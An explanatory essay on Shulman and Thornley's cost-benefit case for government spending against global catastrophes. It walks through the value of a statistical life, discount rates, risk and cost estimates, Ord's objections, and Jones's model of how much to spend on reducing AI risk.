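# Shulman and Thornley on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

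## The paper's claim and how governments put a price on risk of death

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more than they do now on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that the deaths of people alive today are reason enough to do so, even if future generations don't matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis (CBA), which compares a policy's costs with its benefits, both measured in money, to decide whether the policy is worth adopting. Executive orders have required US agencies to do this for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to the chance that most of the population dies. Nearly all their figures are American, but they think the reasoning applies to other countries with some adjustment.

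The better-known case for this kind of spending comes from longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists worry most about existential catastrophes, which are events that permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, cite a common definition with the same two parts. A catastrophe is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many thousands of years. Shulman and Thornley instead base their calculations on global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. A nuclear war that killed 6 billion people and left survivors who eventually rebuilt would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

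Longtermists argue that an existential catastrophe would be so bad mainly because it would prevent so many future people from living. Many people don't see that as an overwhelming loss, and those who do have trouble setting a limit on what to spend to prevent it. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reported a calculation for asteroids based on future lives. With 3 quadrillion future people valued at $50,000 each, the loss from extinction is $150 quintillion, and spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence "makes sense". That is more than nine times the size of the world economy. Shulman and Thornley leave future people out of their calculation and find that it still supports a large increase in spending.

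The paper defends two theses that can be held separately. The first is that governments should fund every measure against global catastrophe whose benefits to their citizens exceed its costs, and that this would mean doing much more than they do today. Whether that is right depends mostly on estimates of how likely the catastrophes are, how far a given programme would reduce the risk, and what it would cost. The second thesis is about what longtermists should ask of governments. They might be expected to want more, but Shulman and Thornley think they should ask only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens will willingly pay for the sake of future people. A longtermist could accept all the paper's estimates and still reject this advice, because it also depends on premises about democratic politics and about how little additional safety the extra money would buy.

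### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with dollars, an agency needs a price for reducing the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $700 to remove it. Together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation, though nobody can say whose. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total that people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together save one life in expectation, so the VSL in this group is $7 million.

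Economists estimate the $700 from surveys or from people's behavior. In surveys, they ask a representative sample how much they would pay for a given cut in risk, often about 1 in 10,000. These answers are called stated preferences. Revealed preferences are inferred from what people spend on bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, or from how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If a job carries an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $700 more than an otherwise similar safe job, the workers who take it are trading money for risk at the same rate as the 10,000 people in the example. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones tend to use surveys, according to a review by the economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi that Shulman and Thornley cite. An obvious weakness of wage studies is that they rely on workers knowing roughly how dangerous the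 job is and having other jobs to choose from.

The VSL is the rate at which people trade money against small risks, not the price of a particular person's life. None of the 10,000 people has agreed to die for $7 million, and probably none would. Someone facing certain death might give everything she owned to escape it, which for most people is much less than $7 million. The VSL only makes sense for policies that give many people a small benefit, without anyone knowing in advance who will survive because of it. Measures against catastrophe are like this, at least beforehand, because they slightly reduce each citizen's chance of dying. Unlike road deaths, however, the deaths from a catastrophe would come all at once. Shulman and Thornley apply a price that people have set on ordinary hazards to this unusual one.

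Shulman and Thornley use the US Department of Transportation's figures for 2021, which have a central value of $11.8 million and range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty. At the central value, each person in the example would pay $1,180 instead of $700. They give similar 2021 figures for other agencies, about $12.2 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and $12.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services. For their most cautious calculation, they use $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range.

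The official figure has since risen to $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page in effect since March 2026. The department has kept the method it adopted in 2013 and adjusts the result each year for prices and real incomes. Its table starts at $9.1 million for 2012, so the $7 million in the paper is lower than every central value since then. The rise from $11.8 million to $14.2 million is about 20%, but it would be a mistake to increase the paper's benefits by 20% and change nothing else, because part of the rise is inflation, which also makes vaccines and laboratories more expensive.

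In January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the dollar value of lives saved when it sets clean air rules for fine particles and ozone, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the EPA's reason was that the old comparisons conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The agency said it would still quantify the emissions its rules avoid, but would leave out the dollar values while it considered other techniques. Viscusi, who more than four decades ago helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented" and that the change would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation.

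The change covers two pollutants, and the Department of Transportation still publishes its VSL. But the EPA's reason is a problem for Shulman and Thornley's political case, which relies on CBA already being a standard tool. Researchers can study deaths from dirty air, but no global catastrophe in the paper's sense has ever happened, so every probability in the calculation is a judgement. An official who finds the health benefits of cleaner air too uncertain to price will probably be at least as hard to convince about engineered pandemics.

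### Discounting

Money spent today may prevent deaths only years from now, and CBA counts later benefits for less. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits shrink when an analyst converts them to today's value. For a benefit of $100 that arrives in ten years, at a rate of 7%:

$100 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $51

At 3% the same benefit is worth about $74. The usual justification is that money could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and that people prefer good things sooner.

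The choice of discount rate matters much more over long periods. Moving from 7% to 2% raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by about 60%, but it multiplies the present value of a benefit a century away by about 120. An argument that depends on distant generations can therefore succeed or fail depending on the rate, while the benefit of preventing deaths in the next ten years loses at most about half its value at 7%. One practical advantage of counting only the near term is that Shulman and Thornley can accept a high official rate and still make their case.

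The paper's discount rates, 3% and 7%, come from Circular A-4, a 2003 document from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that reviews regulations. OMB replaced the circular in November 2023, but the guidance has since changed back. According to OMB (2023), the replacement followed public comment, external peer review and review by other agencies. It set a default rate of 2%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, it also dropped the 7% rate and let the default fall gradually for effects after 2079, eventually to 1.1%.

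The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and lasted less than a year. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. EDGI, in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, quotes the order and objects that experts widely support the 2% rate, which favours policies that protect future generations. OMB carried out the order in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. So the 3% and 7% rates that Shulman and Thornley took from the old guidance are again the official ones for regulatory analysis. Their cautious case, which would have looked needlessly severe under the 2023 circular, now uses the upper official rate of 7%.

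Most of what the paper recommends is spending, but Circular A-4 covers regulation. Federal spending has its own guidance, Circular A-94, as OMB's *Public Comment on Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023) explains. The new rates OMB published under Circular A-94 in March 2026 do not replace the 3% and 7% discount rates. OMB (2026) restricts the new rates to lease-purchase decisions and cost-effectiveness analyses, and excludes regulatory analysis and the benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

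### Earlier versions of the argument

Shulman and Thornley name a precedent for pricing a catastrophe by its victims, the American judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Walsh (2017) goes through Posner's asteroid example in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*. A strike that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion, or $2 million per life. With a yearly probability of 1 in 250,000, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, which Walsh compares with actual spending of about $50 million. Posner's total covers victims all over the world, whereas the main calculation in Shulman and Thornley's paper counts only Americans, which makes spending harder to justify.

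*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) also uses asteroids as its example, but it values preventing extinction by counting all future human lives. With so many lives counted, protection looks very cheap, at about $2.50 per life-year saved in the Lifeboat Foundation's report of Matheny's result. Matheny also saw that spending could be justified without counting future generations. In a passage quoted by RealClearScience, he notes that even if humanity expected to die out within a generation, ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence.

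Shulman and Thornley build on that second idea and object to how Matheny uses the first. In their view, longtermists should not include all future lives when calculating a programme's cost per life and then tell governments that it beats the thresholds of ordinary CBA, because agencies meant those thresholds for a different count of lives. If governments funded every programme that passed this test, most citizens would find the level of spending unacceptable.

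*The far future argument for confronting catastrophic threats to humanity* (Baum, 2015) is the closest forerunner of the paper's political side. Baum observes that many people aren't motivated to help the far future but do care about the near future, or about themselves and their communities. He reviews practical measures and finds that most of them, covering most of the total threat, can be justified on grounds such people could accept. Some also bring benefits unrelated to catastrophes, and governments can build them into work they already do. The remaining measures can be justified only by their benefits to the far future, and Shulman and Thornley face the same problem with refuges for rebuilding civilization.

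Shulman gave his own rough version in an October 2021 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. US agencies will pay up to $4 million to save a citizen's life, so the death of all Americans would be a loss of $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction over the next century is one in six, an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord, then removing a hundredth of that risk, or about 0.17 percentage points, would be worth $2.2 trillion to the United States. According to the programme's summary, the likely ratio of benefits to costs is over 1,000 to 1.

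That calculation is rough, with one assumption that lowers the result and another that raises it. The $4 million is only about a third of the Department of Transportation's value at the time, but without discounting, a death in ninety years counts as much as one tomorrow. The paper uses a decade instead of a century and applies a discount rate, and its ratios are far smaller.

The paper has appeared in three versions. Shulman and Thornley posted the first on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March 2023. The second was a 2024 working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford where Thornley then worked. That version lists Shulman as an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (Shulman and Thornley 2024). The third is a chapter in the open-access volume *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2025.

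The argument barely changed between the 2023 version and the 2025 revision. Shulman and Thornley moved the start of the decade they consider from 2023 to 2025 and updated some forecasts. One forecast, from the forecasting site Metaculus, fell from 9.6% to 7.6%. It gives the probability that, at some point before 2100, an engineered pathogen will cut the human population by at least a tenth within a five-year period. The estimated cost of the whole programme stayed under $400 billion for the decade, and the revision still uses the VSL for 2021.

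## The calculation for the whole package, step by step

Shulman and Thornley first estimate the chance of a global catastrophe in the next ten years. Then they price a package of measures against it and value the reduction in risk it would bring. The starting risk is not part of the benefit-cost ratio, but it limits how much risk a package can remove, and a reduction of a given size is more plausible when the starting risk is large.

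### The risk

Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on published estimates, and the ones they combine are Toby Ord's for the next hundred years. Ord gives 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The sum would be 18%, but he states his estimates on the condition that no other existential catastrophe happens first. So they multiply the chances of escaping each danger:

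1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A constant risk of about 1.85% per decade adds up to 17% over a century. An event that kills at least 5 billion out of fewer than 9 billion people kills at least 5/9 of them, so an American's risk of dying in one over the decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6.5% of Americans will die of something else in that time, which lowers this to roughly 1%. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, but it is closer to eight times based on the 41,000 road deaths a year that they cite.

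Several of these steps are assumptions. The assumption that the three dangers are independent probably matters least, since plausible correlations would barely change the total. The assumption that the risk stays constant is more doubtful. Shulman and Thornley mention that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, though they expect the world to be better prepared by then. They also assume that Americans are as likely to die as anyone else. In a nuclear war, Americans might be more likely to die than average because their cities are targets, or less likely because a rich country can buy food.

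The nuclear figure also depends on the assumption that a full-scale war would kill at least 5 billion people. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, so nearly all of his 5% covers wars that humanity would recover from. Most of the deaths would come from famine, after smoke from burning cities cooled the planet and ruined harvests. In a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which Shulman and Thornley cite, Luisa Rodriguez expects such a famine to kill 5.5 billion people after a US-Russian exchange. Some scientists doubt that the cooling would be so severe, and Shulman himself expects fewer deaths, though still billions. Leaving out nuclear war lowers the century's risk to about 13% and the decade's to 1.35%.

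Other estimates of the chance of nuclear war vary widely. Shulman and Thornley's own is about 3% for the century, while Rodriguez's average of expert and forecaster estimates is 0.38% a year for a war between the United States and Russia, which compounds to more than 30% over a century. The 3% figure for pandemics is probably too low for this purpose, because it leaves out a plague that kills 6 billion people but spares enough to rebuild. The AI figure may be too high, since an existential catastrophe could leave people alive but permanently powerless.

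### The cost

The package consists of measures that other bodies had already proposed, and Shulman and Thornley add up the costs in a footnote:

| Measure | Cost over ten years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence in President Biden's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion | 55% |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory covering the United States | $122.4 billion | 38% |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | under 1% |
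| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion | 3% |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 3% |
| Total | $319.6 billion | 100% |

The budget request was for $88.2 billion over five years, and Shulman and Thornley double that figure. The request includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, and better protective equipment. The observatory would monitor waterways and wastewater for biological agents that are becoming more common, so it could detect a new pathogen without anyone having to know in advance what to look for. It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

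Biosecurity therefore takes about 94% of the money, or roughly $30 billion a year, compared with about $3 billion in US biosecurity spending in 2019. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures but gets 3% of the budget. The paper doesn't break down either of the $10 billion amounts. Shulman and Thornley then round the total up to $400 billion, which adds $80 billion, or eight times the amount budgeted for AI.

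The nuclear measures are cheap because many are promises or treaties, such as promises to take American missiles off hair-trigger alert and to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons, or a revived treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Some need the agreement of other governments, which a US budget can't guarantee. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that experts disagree about what the measures would achieve.

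### The benefit

Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points (pp), for example from 1.85% to 1.75%. An American's own risk of death then falls by 5/9 of that, which they round down to 0.055pp. With 330 million Americans and the lowest official VSL, the calculation runs:

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives saved in expectation

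181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit at 7% for the full ten years, as if the government paid the whole bill on the first day and the risk fell only at the end. The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans living now, and the rest to Americans who aren't yet alive. The benefit to those living now is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

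The package costs about $1,210 per citizen and provides a benefit worth about $1,960. It breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or by about 0.08 if only Americans alive today count. The result also depends on the assumption of equal exposure, under which a catastrophe would kill five in nine Americans. If it would kill only a third, the benefit drops to about $390 billion, slightly less than the package costs.

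The threshold of 5 billion deaths is higher than usual. Thornley explained that it brings the ratio above 1 without counting smaller disasters, and that he was less sure the more common thresholds of 1 billion deaths or a tenth of the population would do so. With a threshold of 1 billion, Shulman and Thornley could assume only that one American in nine would die, and a 0.1pp cut would be worth about $130 billion. Although the higher threshold may look chosen to suit the answer, it also leaves out the package's effect on catastrophes that kill 1 or 2 billion people, and it makes the 0.1pp cut harder to achieve, because the cut has to come from the very worst events.

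Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5pp a better estimate than 0.1pp. If they also use the central VSL of $11.8 million and the lower official discount rate of 3%, the benefit is $8.05 trillion and the ratio is over 20. The same formula gives the combinations in between:

| Cut in risk | VSL | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05pp | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion | 0.8 |
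| 0.1pp | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1pp | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4.0 |
| 0.5pp | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| 0.5pp | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20.1 |

Together, the official inputs multiply the ratio by about 2.5, and Shulman and Thornley's own judgement about the size of the cut multiplies it by five.

As a check, Shulman and Thornley repeat the calculation with quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a health economist's unit in which one QALY is a year of life in full health. Analysts in the US often cite $50,000 per QALY as the most a treatment should cost. That figure dates from the mid-1990s, and adjusting it for inflation and growth gives more than $100,000. At $100,000 per QALY, a 0.1pp cut is worth about $412 billion, so the package only just passes. This is lower than the $646 billion based on the VSL because the average American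 in the calculation has about 44 years left to live, so a VSL of $7 million values each year at nearly $160,000. At $50,000 per QALY, the cut would be worth half as much and the package would fail, although they believe many of its parts would still pass.

All these figures leave out some benefits. The package would save foreigners as well as Americans. Preventing a death from nuclear winter or an engineered plague may also be worth more than preventing a death on the road, since both the EPA and the British Treasury have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents.

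### The evidence for the cut in risk

Shulman and Thornley use a thought experiment, not a study, to argue that the package would cut the risk by 0.1pp. They say a full defence would take more space than they have. They imagine a vast number of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ in everything we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing in proportion to the evidence for it. Shulman and Thornley claim that in at least one world in 1,000 the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade, and they call this "a low bar".

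The thought experiment makes the number easier to picture but isn't evidence for it. Shulman and Thornley's own estimate of the risk implies that 18 or 19 of the 1,000 worlds suffer a global catastrophe this decade. The package must prevent the catastrophe in one of those worlds to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and in five to reduce it by 0.5. Preventing one in 18 seems plausible for a tenfold increase in biosecurity spending together with the AI and nuclear work. Preventing five in 18 is a much stronger claim, particularly as an observatory that takes years to build protects only part of the decade. If the true risk were a tenth of what Ord's figures imply, the package would have to prevent more than half of all global catastrophes to achieve even the 0.1-point reduction.

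The paper's case for biosecurity spending, in another footnote, is better supported. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Cutting it by a fifth, to 0.8%, would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biosecurity measures cost. Shulman and Thornley think such a cut "seems easily achievable". They also note that Cutler and Summers assumed 625,000 American deaths, while the confirmed total is now over 1.2 million.

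This argument covers 94% of the budget, though not the AI and nuclear items, and it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. It still depends on a judgement about how well the measures work, because they would have to prevent nearly one in five COVID-sized pandemics, or reduce the damage by as much. But people can check that judgement against past outbreaks, unlike the claim about 1,000 worlds.

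### Ord's objections and Thornley's replies

Ord, whose risk estimates the calculation uses, objected to it when the paper first appeared. He sympathized with the idea that concern for living people justifies substantial spending on these risks, but he didn't think the figures quite supported it.

Ord's main complaint was that the calculation averages over the whole package. The government can buy some parts without the others, and CBA requires each part to be worth its own cost. Suppose that half of the $400 billion delivers three-quarters of the benefit. That half buys about $485 billion of benefit for $200 billion, while the other half buys only about $160 billion for the same money and should be dropped. The package as a whole still passes, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. When the average benefit only slightly exceeds the average cost, some parts will probably fail the test, so Ord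 expected ordinary CBA to support a notably more modest package.

He also pointed out that officials usually disapprove of cost-benefit analyses that base a large spending decision on a speculative number. Even if the package were marginally worth funding, it wouldn't be a high priority for a government with limited attention.

Finally, the argument is weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and Ord put its official VSL, about £2 million, at roughly a fifth of the central American one. A British government that paid for the package would therefore get about 25 times less benefit for its own citizens. The factor is closer to 14 if the British VSL is compared with the $7 million in the cautious calculation, but the package still fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin. Even the ratio of 20 falls to 0.8 when divided by 25. Britain could build a smaller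 observatory for much less money, though it would protect the world less.

Thornley agreed that a more detailed analysis would have to look at the parts separately, but replied that the ratio of 1.6 comes from cautious assumptions: the rounded-up cost, the payment up front, the lowest VSL, the highest discount rate, the 0.1pp cut, and no credit for preventing smaller catastrophes. With more reasonable values, he thought it plausible that each measure would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. Ord answered that, if so, the rounded-off version doesn't establish the conclusion, and a better version should use the more precise figures. Thornley then wrote a new paragraph for the paper, with the 0.5pp estimate and the ratio above 20.

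That paragraph answers much of the complaint about averages, since parts of a package can be several times worse than the average and still pass if the average is 20. It does less to answer the complaint about speculation, because most of the improvement comes from replacing one unsupported number with a larger one. Thornley accepted that speculative estimates are a major problem, and suggested that an unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but it won't reassure an official who suspects the estimates are biased.

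Thornley proposed that smaller countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1pp. On the cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that splits the bill. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every party would gain. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. CBA had suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone and would gain more if others joined. The precedent applies less well to Britain, because on these numbers Britain would have no reason to start without partners.

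### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows that funding every measure that passes the test can be a mistake when the measures are large. It expresses the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that a society would permanently give up to avert it.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless averted. Society would give up 40% of consumption to avert either one, but only 60% to avert both. If averting each costs 35%, each project passes on its own, yet society does best by averting only one, because people who have already made one large sacrifice feel the next one more. After giving up 40% for the first, society would give up only 20 more points of the remaining 60 for the second, or 33%, which is less than the 35% cost.

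Martin and Pindyck summarise the general result as "benefits add, costs multiply", with both measured as changes in wellbeing instead of money. Choosing the best project first and then the next best can miss the best set of projects. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the first is the right choice if society can avert only one, but the best policy is to avert the other two and not the first. They apply the method to seven real dangers, using rough numbers that they call speculative. The benefit of averting each exceeds its cost, but averting all seven isn't best at either of the two levels of risk aversion they focus on. At the lower level, society should leave out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At the higher level, it should avert climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Averting a deadly pandemic is worthwhile at both levels, because society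 would give up at least 16% of consumption for it and the assumed cost is 2%.

Martin and Pindyck's result has an exception for projects that are few and small relative to the economy, where the ordinary rule works. This exception covers most of what Shulman and Thornley propose. Their package costs $40 billion a year, less than 0.2% of US GDP, which wouldn't change anyone's standard of living enough to affect the value of the next project. The problem would appear if governments kept adding measures as long as each one passed, because Martin and Pindyck show that many small projects can add up to a large one. If each project costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should stop after 17 of them at moderate risk aversion, and after six if it is more averse to risk.

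The VSL has a similar limit. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) extend their model to disasters that kill people and warn that a value based on small risks may not hold when multiplied across a population. Multiplying a VSL of $7 million by 330 million Americans gives about $2,300 trillion. That is more than 70 years of current US GDP, and the country couldn't pay it even to save itself.

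In the cautious calculation, the package cuts each American's chance of death by 5.5 in 10,000 over ten years, which is valued at $1,960. That change is fairly close to the small risks for which economists estimate the VSL. The version with a ratio above 20 implies that the average American, children included, would pay about $24,400 for a cut of 28 in 10,000, or nearly $100,000 for a family of four. Few families could afford that, so the higher ratio is less reliable than the lower one even if the 0.5pp is right. The true value may still be large, despite the limits of the VSL. Using mid-range estimates of the VSL, Martin and Pindyck find that society should be willing to permanently give up more than 10% of its consumption to eliminate major pandemics.

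## The same method applied to AI alone

The AI measures cost up to $10 billion over the decade, so they need only a small part of the package's benefit to pay for themselves. On the cautious values, a cut of 0.1pp in the decade's risk is worth $646 billion to Americans. The cut that is worth $10 billion is much smaller:

0.1pp × ($10 billion ÷ $646 billion) ≈ 0.0015pp

That is about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley don't give this number, but it follows from their inputs. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over the century is equivalent to about 1.05% per decade, so the measures would have to remove only about 0.15% of that risk.

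However, Ord's 10% includes catastrophes that leave people alive but powerless, and a calculation based on the VSL gives those no weight. Even if only half of Ord's risk involved mass death, the measures would have to remove just 0.3% of that half. The result depends much more on whose forecast is used.

### Forecasts of the risk

In 2022 the organisation now called the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over 200 people spent four months on the forecasts. They included experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. A catastrophe in the tournament meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*,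 gives these results for AI:

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Spread evenly over the 28 years to 2050, the experts' extinction forecast is about 0.4% per decade. The $10 billion would then have to remove about 0.4% of the risk to pay for itself. On the superforecasters' figure, it would have to remove about 14%. That is a demanding target for a programme whose effects nobody has measured, though 14% is somewhat too high. The calculation assumes that a catastrophe would kill five in nine Americans, but extinction would kill them all, and correcting for that lowers the target to about 8%. The superforecasters also placed almost none of the risk before 2030.

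The forum post applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' figures. A 0.73% chance of losing at least a tenth of the population by 2050 means about 270,000 American deaths in expectation. Cutting that risk by 1% of its size, from 0.73% to about 0.723%, saves about 2,700 lives. This is worth about $8.4 billion to the United States if each life is valued at $7 million, the discount rate is 3%, and every death is counted at the end of the period. The same proportional cut in the risk of extinction from AI is worth $3.4 billion.

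At the 7% discount rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the $8.4 billion falls to about $2.9 billion. With the experts' 5% forecast and the 3% discount rate, it rises to nearly $58 billion. The choice of forecaster and discount rate therefore changes the answer by a factor of about 20, and none of these figures accounts for what a 1% cut would cost. The post also treats every catastrophe as if it killed exactly 10% of people, so its figures are lower bounds. The forecasts were made before ChatGPT's release, which makes them weak evidence about AI in the coming decade.

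### Jones's model of how much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how large a programme to reduce AI risk should be, whereas Shulman and Thornley ask whether a given programme passes a cost-benefit test. His paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and he uses the comparison mainly to motivate a second calculation. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. With GDP per person at about $85,000, that sum spread over two decades comes to more than 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removes the risk.

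To allow for money that removes only some of it, Jones models a person who divides income between consumption and safety. The danger comes once, at the end of a first period of about ten years, and the person either dies or goes on to enjoy the rest of life. The best amount to spend satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × [βV ÷ (u′(c) × c)]

- s is the share of income spent on safety.
- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
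- δ is the probability of extinction at that level of spending.
- V is the wellbeing the person can expect after the danger has passed, and β discounts it to today.
- c is consumption, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of it. Dividing by u′(c) × c turns the value of future life into a multiple of consumption.

If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000, the term in square brackets is about 180. Jones suggests 1% for δ and at least 0.01 for η, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

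The full version replaces the guess about η with a curve on which each extra dollar buys less safety. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and one year's entire GDP would remove half of that half. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
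|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. With no weight on future people, society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it should spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. In the baseline, an initial risk of 0.1% is low enough that society should spend nothing.

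The percentages seem to rest on a mistake in the units, though. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a baseline in which spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That costs about $85,000 per person, but cutting the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. The best policy in the baseline costs about 1.6 years of GDP in total, although Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP. The model appears to measure spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which makes safety look ten times too valuable. With years used throughout, the best amount to spend is zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where it falls to about 3%.

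The $100,000 figure still holds after this correction, since it is only the price of removing the entire 1% risk. A large programme can still be justified if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With an initial risk of 5% and the other baseline values unchanged, the corrected model supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

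The correction also shows how little Jones's baseline assumes spending can reduce the risk. On his curve, $10 billion reduces it by about 0.0001pp, far less than the 0.0015pp that Shulman and Thornley's AI measures need. But the first $10 billion on the curve is hardly more productive than the next, whereas a real programme would start with the cheapest and most promising work. Jones's model is therefore a poor guide to whether the first $10 billion is worth spending, and more useful for showing how much evidence of effectiveness a government would need before it spent hundreds of billions.

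### Comments on the model, and what governments spend now

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a conference response to the paper, the economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York redoes the rough calculation in dollars. He multiplies the $100,000 by Jones's 0.01 for effectiveness, putting question marks over the 0.01, and gets $1,000 per person. For the whole country, that is about $340 billion once, or $34 billion a year for a decade, but the baseline has each person paying about $14,000 every year.

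Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid-19, which caused identifiable deaths and called for measures with fairly clear costs. He suggests climate change as another benchmark. Its probabilities are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete, yet the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% on mitigation and prevention. He warns that framing and overconfidence may distort the survey of AI researchers, and quotes critics who think its questions assume the perspective of people already worried about extinction. He also says that people who dislike not knowing the odds may want to plan for the worst plausible probability rather than the average one, which could favour more spending.

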